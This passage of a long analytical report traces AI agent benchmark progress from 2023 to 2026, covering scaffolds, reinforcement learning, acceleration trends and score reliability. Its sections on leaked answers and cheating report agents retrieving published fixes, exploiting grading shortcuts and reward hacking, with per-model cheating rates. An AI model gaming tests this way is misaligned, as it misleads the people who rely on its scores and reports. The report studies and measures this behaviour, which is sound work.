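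Astra partly made up for the poor feedback of the standard scaffold, although Zhang and colleagues argue that no better model can do this. In that scaffold, it wrote compact notes on rules, coordinates and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, and scored eight times as high as Sol.

### More steps, more thinking, more attempts

An agent's score also depends on how much computing it may use during the test. The effect of a step budget can be separated from the model's in the same way as a scaffold's. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.1% with 15 steps and 35.6% with 100, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% and 62.9%. Of the 35.8-point gap between the lowest and highest scores, the newer model accounts for about 60% and the larger budget for 40%. The larger budget helped the newer model much more, adding 20 points to its score compared with 8.5 for the older one, so a tight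 budget can hide part of a model's progress.

More reasoning before each action does not reliably help. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 cases, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. On ARC-AGI-3, raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard scaffold but less than one point with OpenAI's settings, which kept the earlier reasoning so that the model had little need to redo it.

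Developers can also let an agent try each task several times. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Sol kept failing many of the same tasks; if every attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would solve 96%. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt, so changing the model raised the score more than giving Sol three extra attempts did.

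Success within four attempts counts a task as solved if any attempt works, even if the agent couldn't tell which one. Having to choose one attempt is harder. On OSWorld, selecting one of ten attempts at each task raised the Agent S3 framework's score by 6.6 points. That put it above the human success rate about two months before any agent got there with a single attempt per task, but running several attempts multiplies the cost.

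### How scaffold techniques became trained behaviour

Many early scaffolds made models plan, keep notes and check results, which the models did not do on their own. When a scaffold raises an agent's success rate, a developer can train the next model on the successful attempts, and that model learns to plan or take notes without a special prompt. OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation and with summaries of long histories, as it runs them in ChatGPT and Codex.

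This would explain why AgentOccam helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5. *Harness-Bench* (2026) offers some wider support. Among seven models on its tasks with images and other media, those with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds, with a correlation of −0.57. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues object that developers have redesigned their scaffolds as models improved rather than removing parts. Both observations can be true, because instructions on how to think become redundant but a model still depends on other software to store its history and run its commands.

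Training of this kind prevents a clean split between gains from the model and gains from the scaffold. If a model learned to plan inside its developer's scaffold, its score in Terminus 2 includes skills that the scaffold helped to produce. The model may also do worse in Terminus 2 because the tools are unfamiliar, so testing every model in the same scaffold can still favour some of them. To separate the two causes fully, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with its scaffold and once without.

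The effects of scaffolds and models are also hard to separate on public leaderboards. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimates that scaffolds span 37.6 points and models 47.9 on SWE-bench, the main test of software repair. But it presents these figures only as associations, because a team that puts more effort into its scaffold may also tune it to a particular model.

### Shares by period

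The table gives the best-supported split for each period. All shares are in percentage points of score.

| Period | Gain | Models | Scaffolds and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | WebArena: GPT-4, 14.4%, to AgentOccam, about 43% | 7% | 93% |
| Feb–Sep 2025 | OSWorld-Verified: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 15 steps, 27.1%, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 100, 62.9% | 60% | 40%, all from extra steps |
| Apr 2025–Apr 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.0: GPT-4.1 in Terminus 2, 14.6%, to GPT-5.5 in the best scaffold, 82.0% | 87% | 13% |
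| Spring 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1: Claude Opus 4.7 in Terminus 2, 66.1%, to Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, 83.1% | 81% | 19% |
| Summer 2026 | ARC-AGI-3: GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8%, to GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | 60–84% | 16–40% |

The OSWorld row shows the largest effect the step budget could have had. The official leaderboard lists both models with 100 steps, so the 27.3-point difference between those two scores comes entirely from the change of model.

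The rows come from different benchmarks, so differences between tasks may explain part of the change after 2024. They probably don't explain all of it, because GPT-5 has a large lead over GPT-4o on WebChoreArena, which uses the same websites on which scaffolds had mattered most. For WebArena's own tasks after 2024, the evidence is too weak to estimate how much of the gain came from models, because most of the top systems combined a newer model with their own scaffold and the original grading hid much of the difference between models.

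## Did progress speed up after reasoning models and agentic reinforcement learning arrived?

Progress on software tasks very probably sped up. The length of tasks that the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every eight months before the first reasoning models, and about every four to five months afterwards. On desktop tasks, whether progress sped up depends on which early score is used as the starting point. On website tasks, measured progress slowed down.

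### How the training works

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or acts. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning on math and programming problems, where a program can check the answer. Agentic reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole attempts at a task. The model clicks, types or runs commands until it stops, then receives a reward based on the outcome.

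A common method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it for mathematics. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its group-relative advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then makes every action in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

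Suppose an agent tries eight times to duplicate two slides in a presentation and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common failure does. The model can learn this way without demonstrations of the right clicks, which matters because few recordings of people using computers exist.

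The method has three difficulties on long tasks:

- **Sparse reward.** If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time gets a mixed group of eight, with at least one success and one failure, only 8% of the time. At a 12% success rate, 64% of groups are mixed, and at 50%, nearly all are.
- **Slow environments.** A model can answer a mathematics problem without waiting for anything, but a desktop agent has to wait for the screen after every action. If each of 30 actions takes ten seconds, eight attempts use 40 minutes of machine time. Developers therefore run many simulated environments at once.
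- **Credit over long attempts.** Every action in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, including a wrong click that the agent later undid. In a failed attempt, 29 good actions share the blame for one bad one.

The sparse reward problem, in which an agent succeeds too rarely to learn from its own attempts, may help explain the timing. The best agents completed about 12% of OSWorld's tasks in April 2024, which was often enough to learn this way. Developers usually get a weaker model to that point by first training it to imitate successful examples. Agents also have less to learn from when they nearly always succeed. At a 95% success rate, only 34% of groups of eight attempts include both a success and a failure, so developers have to keep finding harder tasks.

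### Scores before and after training

The clearest evidence that this training works comes from small open-weight models that researchers tested before and after. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on WebArena's websites and generated new practice tasks from the ones it had failed. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method based on group-relative advantages. For desktop tasks, Yutori lists scores for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and for DART-GUI-7B, which a team including the Chinese research institute BIGAI made from UI-TARS-1.5-7B by reinforcement learning. Yutori also lists two versions of a larger ByteDance agent, UI-TARS.

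| Model and training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WebRL | WebArena-Lite | 4.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WebAgent-R1 | WebArena-Lite | 8.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, WebAgent-R1 | WebArena-Lite | 6.1% | 33.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B to DART-GUI-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% (50 steps) | 40.5% (30 steps) |
| UI-TARS, July 2025, to UI-TARS-2 | OSWorld-Verified | 41.8% (100 steps) | 53.1% (100 steps) |

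The gains on WebArena-Lite are the largest, but part of them came from imitation learning. In the WebRL experiments, imitation learning alone raised Llama's score to about 21%, and reinforcement learning roughly doubled that. The models also started with almost no skill at browsing.

DART-GUI-7B better shows what reinforcement learning adds to a model that can already use a computer. It gained 0.60 in log-odds, even though it had fewer steps, and the OSWorld team verified the score in January 2026. The best Claude models took about four months to improve by as much. UI-TARS-2 gained 0.46, but ByteDance also gave it more training data of other kinds, so the gain can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. Stronger specialised models followed, such as H Company's Holo3, which scored 80.4% in April 2026, but the leaderboard has no score for Holo3 before its desktop training.

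OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025, was the first prominent product of this approach. OpenAI combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, and reported a score of 38.1% on the original OSWorld. In 2024, GPT-4o had completed about 5% of the tasks when working from screenshots. The gain is about 2.5 in log-odds, but OpenAI didn't publish scores that separate the effect of the training from the effects of more steps and a better scaffold.

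Results from a later model give some idea of how much the desktop training mattered. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model from April 2025, was much better than the Computer-Using Agent's base model at most things, yet it scored only 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps, compared with 30.5% for the older Computer-Using Agent. When researchers paired o3 with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find things on the screen, the pair reached 51.0%. Reasoning evidently helped on desktop tasks, but only when the system could also locate where to click.

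### Testing for a change of pace on OSWorld

If the new training sped up progress, OSWorld scores should have risen faster after January 2025 than before. For the five main Claude models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, a line fitted to 100-step scores by release date rises by 0.15 in log-odds, or 3.3 percentage points, a month.

The earlier period is hard to measure because it has only a few usable scores, all from the original OSWorld, while the later line uses the version repaired in July 2025. The repairs could have raised or lowered scores by an unknown amount, so only the slopes within each version are comparable. The slope before 2025 also depends on the starting point chosen.

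| Earlier scores | Earlier pace, log-odds a month | Later pace | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent with any input, April to October 2024: 12.24% to 14.9% | 0.04 | 0.15 | About four times faster |
| Screenshots only, April to October 2024: 5.26% to 14.9% | 0.18 | 0.15 | Slightly slower |
| The same scores, counted from GPT-4V's release to developers in November 2023 | 0.10 | 0.15 | About 1.5 times faster |
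| The same, with later models also limited to 15 steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |

The third row is the fairest comparison of dates, because the later line also uses release dates. The fourth is the fairest comparison of conditions, because the first OSWorld agents had at most 15 steps, but its later scores stop with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Each earlier slope joins just two points, so no row deserves much confidence.

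Moving the break by a few weeks changes the answer again. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the best reported score on the original benchmark jumped from 14.9% to the Computer-Using Agent's 38.1%. If that jump is counted in the earlier period, progress from April 2024 to January 2025 averaged 0.16 a month, almost the same as afterwards. Some of the jump came from allowing more steps, since Anthropic had already reported 22.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a higher step limit.

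In percentage points, by contrast, progress sped up in every row of the table, from between 0.4 and 1.5 points a month to between 2.3 and 3.3. An S-curve produces this pattern because it steepens as scores approach 50%. At a steady 0.15 log-odds a month, a score of 12% rises by about 1.6 points a month and a score of 50% by nearly four. A chart of OSWorld percentages would therefore appear to show acceleration in 2025 even if the pace in log-odds had not changed.

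### METR's time horizons

Time horizons avoid the S-curve problem because they have no ceiling until the benchmark runs out of long tasks. The data also go back to 2019. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's revised set of tasks later gave 131 days for models released since 2023. METR (2026) still found 196 days for the whole period since 2019, because that period includes the slower early years.

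The 131-day figure covers models from both before and after reasoning models arrived, so it can't show when the change happened. Comparing individual models on METR's original tasks gives a rough idea. Between GPT-4 (5.4 minutes, March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (30 minutes, October 2024), which does not reason at length, the horizon doubled every 239 days. Between o1-preview (22 minutes, September 2024) and Claude Opus 4.5 (289 minutes, November 2025), it doubled every 118 days. If the second series ends instead with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 151 days. Either way, progress was about 1.6 to 2 times as fast as in the first series.

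These numbers also show no immediate jump from reasoning on agentic software tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after o1-preview and had a longer horizon without the new kind of training. The confidence intervals overlap, but a large effect would probably have been visible. Greenblatt had considered it plausible that heavy investment in reinforcement learning would bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was faster than the historical rate but "not much faster", with no very large jumps.

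Several people have checked whether the trend comes from METR's method. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although some assumptions changed the horizons by a factor of more than two. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and distort the trend.

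Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same improvement. They re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from how 26 AI systems performed on them, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

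That flat stretch, which the best agents crossed in 2023 and 2024, is unlikely to explain the faster pace METR has measured since 2024. Crossing it could have inflated their measured progress in those years, which would make the true acceleration larger than METR's figures suggest. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's curve thus seems to track general ability on these tasks quite well, even where its numbers are poor estimates of an actual time horizon.

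### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI looked for the same change in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, including some without any agentic tasks. The index places all models on one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In an analysis of models up to December 2025, two straight lines that meet at a break fitted the best scores better than a single line did. The best-fitting break was on April 8, 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% range for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

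The estimated break came five months before o1-preview's release, and even the latest plausible date, in August 2024, precedes it. This makes it harder to attribute the change to reasoning models. One explanation is that the fitted trend lines had to meet. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the best fit would put the bend before the jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a jump when it compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. It judged each curve by how well it predicted scores up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. On the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well,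 so the data do not prove a sharp break.

In Epoch AI's newer data, which run to the end of August 2026, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

Scores on the fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. In this test, models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

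### Targeted training and higher spending

The WeirdML result supports one of the main objections to a general acceleration, which is that developers began to train for the skills that benchmarks measure. Progress sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a program can check an answer and turn it into a reward. The comparison between o3 and the Computer-Using Agent also supports this objection, because o3 was the better reasoner but lagged on desktop tasks without special desktop training.

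The acceleration can be real even if this objection is correct, since an agent that learned to edit spreadsheets because OSWorld contains them can still edit them. But the objection does mean that faster progress on targeted tasks is weak evidence of faster progress elsewhere.

Some of the rise in scores after 2024 may reflect longer runs, because reasoning models write more before they act and newer agents take more steps. The OSWorld scores suggest that this effect is substantial. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores rose by 0.16 in log-odds a month with a 100-step limit but by only 0.10 with a 15-step limit. However, extra steps help only a model that can use them. The Computer-Using Agent did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50, while Sonnet 4.5 was still improving.

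On command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 far outscored GPT-4.1 in the same scaffold with fewer tokens and at a lower cost, so spending does not explain the gains. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of this efficiency, since a model trained on a task needs to try fewer things.

### Which kinds of task sped up?

The other benchmarks with scores from both periods disagree with each other. The table gives the average rise in log-odds a month.

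| Benchmark | Earlier period | Later period | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | Jul 2023 – Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 – Feb 2026 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| GAIA (search and tools) | Jan – Oct 2024 | Feb 2025 – Jun 2026 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| AndroidWorld (phones) | May 2024 – Jan 2025 | Jan – Oct 2025 | 0.09 | 0.18–0.28 |

Progress on GAIA became twice as fast. The table leaves out the jump between the two periods, when OpenAI's Deep Research raised the best score from 47.3% to 67.4% in about four months. OpenAI had trained Deep Research to do research on the web, so the jump fits the theory well. The pace for the later period is less certain because its starting score comes from public questions and its final score from private ones.

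The pace of progress on phone tasks at least doubled. The lower of the two later figures assumes that the top score of October 2025 was ten points too high, which is plausible given repeat tests of other agents. The speedup may be partly because developers can run reinforcement learning cheaply on simulated phones.

WebArena is the exception, as progress there slowed. Most of its early gains came from scaffolds, which had already delivered much of the improvement they could by 2025. Its original grading rules also marked many correct attempts by strong models as wrong, which would hide a speed-up. On WebChoreArena, which uses the same websites for more tedious tasks, GPT-5 completed 48.3% of tasks, compared with 3.4% for GPT-4o. The slowdown on WebArena therefore probably has more to do with the benchmark than with web agents.

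Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, came out in May 2025, and the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects, came out in October 2025. Both are too recent to show how fast agents were improving before reasoning models and agentic reinforcement learning arrived. METR's software tasks are the closest substitute for Terminal-Bench. Office work has no comparable substitute, so the rapid gains of 2026 can't show whether reinforcement learning changed the pace there.

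### Did the faster pace last through 2026?

On OSWorld-Verified, the pace held at least until June. The Claude models' scores rose by 0.16 in log-odds a month between February and September 2025, and by 0.15 a month between then and Claude Fable 5. If faulty tasks limit the maximum score to 90%, the pace increased from 0.18 to 0.27. The benchmark has since become too easy to show further progress.

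The best score on Epoch AI's index also rose steadily, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and by 15 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to Fable 5. No later model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August. Claude Opus 5 came closest, 0.9 points behind. By August 13, the record was two points below the trend line, well within the usual scatter. The data end just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, whose large gains on Terminal-Bench and other hard tests suggest that the pause was short.

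By February 2026, AI agents' time horizons were becoming too long for METR's tasks to measure precisely. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is no higher than the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the high end would mean nearly four doublings in ten weeks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and METR (2026) described the expanded task set as nearly saturated in a progress report that month.

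In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Such work is hard to reward automatically, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if reinforcement learning were driving the gains.

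There is also evidence of a second speed-up, at Anthropic. A METR study, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems doing part of the research. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

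Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with a speed-up at Anthropic but not across the industry. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. During the second period, the best score from any company rose at about its usual rate. Anthropic's best model was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 in September 2025 and led by June 2026. Part of Anthropic's faster progress was therefore catching up, which is easier than setting a new record.

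## How far can rising scores be taken as progress on real work?

Rising scores usually mean agents have improved at something, but they are a poor guide to how much work an agent can take over. In one study, maintainers of open-source software would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Scores can also overstate the pace of progress. On one coding benchmark, a newer model's lead over an older one shrank by 60% when testers stopped both from looking up the answers.

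### Faulty grading

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) surveys 17 widely used benchmarks and presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use such tests. The checklist's two main conditions are that only an agent with the intended skill can complete a task, and that the grading program passes an attempt only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks assessed in detail, seven failed the first condition, seven failed the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

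| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every task that is impossible by design | 38 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
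| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can reach the tests | An agent can score 100% without doing any task |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the release | 28 points too low |

Several of these figures are worst cases. The do-nothing agent beat GPT-4o, which scored 35.2% on the airline tasks, but a competent agent would also pass the impossible tasks by refusing them, so its win doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's score was undeserved. On OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked, which is 28% of that section but only 3.5% of the whole benchmark. However, Epoch AI later found serious errors in about 10% of all OSWorld tasks.

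Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One check had counted signs of an attack as success even though the attack might not have worked, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. Closing a shortcut in another check lowered success rates by 10 points.

Repairing a benchmark can also raise scores, as it did on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agents' ranking barely changed, so a faulty benchmark can still show which agents are better, though WebArena's original rules often could not.

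### Leaked answers

SWE-bench consists of real bugs in public software that people have already fixed, so the solutions are usually online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark's checked version increasingly contaminated and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

The successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, also leaked solutions. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding company Cursor, Jain used a language model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix. Cursor then removed each project's history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the tests again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.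 The older Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point.

Newer Claude models looked up answers more often, so the leaks also made progress look greater than it was. Cursor published full scores for both Claude models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test.

| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet and project history | 76.3% | 91.2% | 14.8 | 1.16 |
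| Both restricted | 76.1% | 82.0% | 6.0 | 0.36 |

Blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer could fairly use, which may explain part of the drop. But Opus 4.6 did almost as well without internet access, so the tasks seem to need little outside help. Cursor sells a competing product, but its own model lost the most on SWE-bench Pro. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports a similar problem in an academic test, where agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of early attempts with web access. The researchers discarded those runs and took the agents offline.

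Leaks had a smaller effect on medical questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six question sets. In the worst affected set, the agent found pages containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It was right more than 95% of the time after finding a leaked answer, yet the researchers estimated that leaks inflated scores by no more than 4% overall. One reason is that the agent already knew many of the answers, scoring 72% on the worst affected set without web access. Leaks could matter more on BrowseComp, where models rarely know the answer in advance.

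Some benchmark makers now penalise agents for looking up solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the coding benchmark gives a run zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

### Cheating

Looking up a fix is one of many ways to earn a score without the intended skill. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited the records of 2,385 attempts on 15 agentic benchmarks. They called a score misleading only if the benchmark left a shortcut open, the agent used it, and the grading program gave credit for the result. They then measured the inflation as

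*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

where *S*(exploit) is the score that the agent earned through the shortcut and *S*(intended) is the score on the same task without it. They found evidence of exploited shortcuts in 67.0% of attempts on a benchmark called Frontier Science and in 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. Where they could compare paired scores, *G* was between 0.45 and 1.00.

Those values describe only tasks on which an agent took a shortcut, so they don't show how much a whole benchmark's scores are inflated. Some of the shortcuts were innocent. In one AutoLab task, an agent earned full marks by reproducing a published optimal design for a sorting method, although the benchmark was meant to test whether it could work one out itself.

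In late 2025, CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model that cheated most passed five of the 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the bug. The models CAISI reviewed were older than those in Cursor's study.

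Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

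A high score from a model with a 62.8% cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios needs closer checking than the same score from GPT-6.2 Astra. But Gray Swan designed those scenarios to detect cheating, so the rate doesn't measure how much of the model's score on other benchmarks came from cheating. The low rates show that strong agents need not cheat often.

### Selective reporting

Developers choose the settings for the scores they publish. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra shows how much these settings can vary within one announcement.

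| Benchmark | OpenAI's choice | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Only the tasks that work offline, with partial credit | Unknown, as OpenAI gave no binary score |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Two scaffold settings changed for Astra | 99.9%, compared with 62.7% in the standard scaffold |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | An added instruction to write clean, mergeable code | Unknown |
| ExploitGym | No six-hour time limit | Small, according to OpenAI |
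| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | A limit of 300 turns | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, but 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |

The last row makes the older model look weaker and so widens the lead of Astra, which scored 39.0%. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any reasoning effort. Picking the highest of several runs tends to favour a lucky one, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

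OpenAI disclosed all of these choices in footnotes, and its table includes tests on which Astra scored below a competitor. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, compared with 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Comparing scores from different companies' tables is risky. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared four launches from the same week and found that companies often copied competitors' scores from one another instead of running the tests themselves. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, Meta listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 46.7%, while OpenAI listed it at 18.1% and its successor, Astra, at 41.4%. Anyone who took Sol's score from Meta and Astra's from OpenAI would conclude that the newer model was worse.

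### Would people accept the work?

Even an honest score on a sound benchmark may be weak evidence of usefulness. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written code changes for three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Most of the AI changes had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR's main results count any that failed as rejected.

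METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After that adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the automated tests. Some of the models' changes did not fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but did not meet the project's standards.

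Acceptance also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference became too uncertain to mean much when METR included only the models that were the best of their time. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that they are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, gives a submission zero if it has any fault that would make a maintainer refuse it. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the best model initially scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 47.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 53.3% on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1. That 5.8-point gain is much smaller than the 20.6-point gain between the same models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Better results at the command line evidently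 don't guarantee more acceptable code, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 11.3 points higher than Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench but 2.6 points lower on FrontierCode.

The most direct test is whether people work faster with the tools. In early 2025, when the best models completed 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, METR found that experienced open-source developers were slower when they used AI. By February 2026, METR had evidence that newer models sped developers up. The true effect was probably larger than the effect in the raw data, because some developers declined to take part or left some of their work out of the study. Progress on coding benchmarks did eventually carry over to programming work, but models scoring near 50% had not made the developers in the first study faster.

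Agents' reliability has improved less than their average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) examined whether models released over 24 months gave consistent results, coped with changed conditions and could predict their own failures. Overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench, where pass^k had first exposed the problem, and almost none on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their accuracy had improved more than their reliability. The study predates the models of summer 2026, so it can't show whether they closed the gap.

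### Time and cost per task

Speed was once a serious obstacle. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, June 2025) found that desktop agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. Most of the delay came from the model planning and reviewing its own work, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation on OSWorld 2.0, where the median workflow takes a person 1.6 hours. That makes the agent more than twice as fast, if the offline tasks are typical of the full set. But its partial score was 72.6%, so it left much of the work unfinished. If Astra completed 40% of the workflows, close to the best binary scores of similar systems, it would need about 100 minutes for each one it completed, which is about as long as a person takes. Checking which attempts failed would take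 additional time.

Costs have also fallen. Steel.dev lists Simular Sai at $15.70 per task with a binary score of 28.25%, or about $56 per completed workflow, compared with just under $200 for GPT-5.5 in June. Spread over 1.6 hours, $56 is equivalent to paying a person about $35 an hour, again excluding the cost of checking. Simular reported these figures itself and helped create the benchmark.

### Do benchmarks overstate or understate ability?

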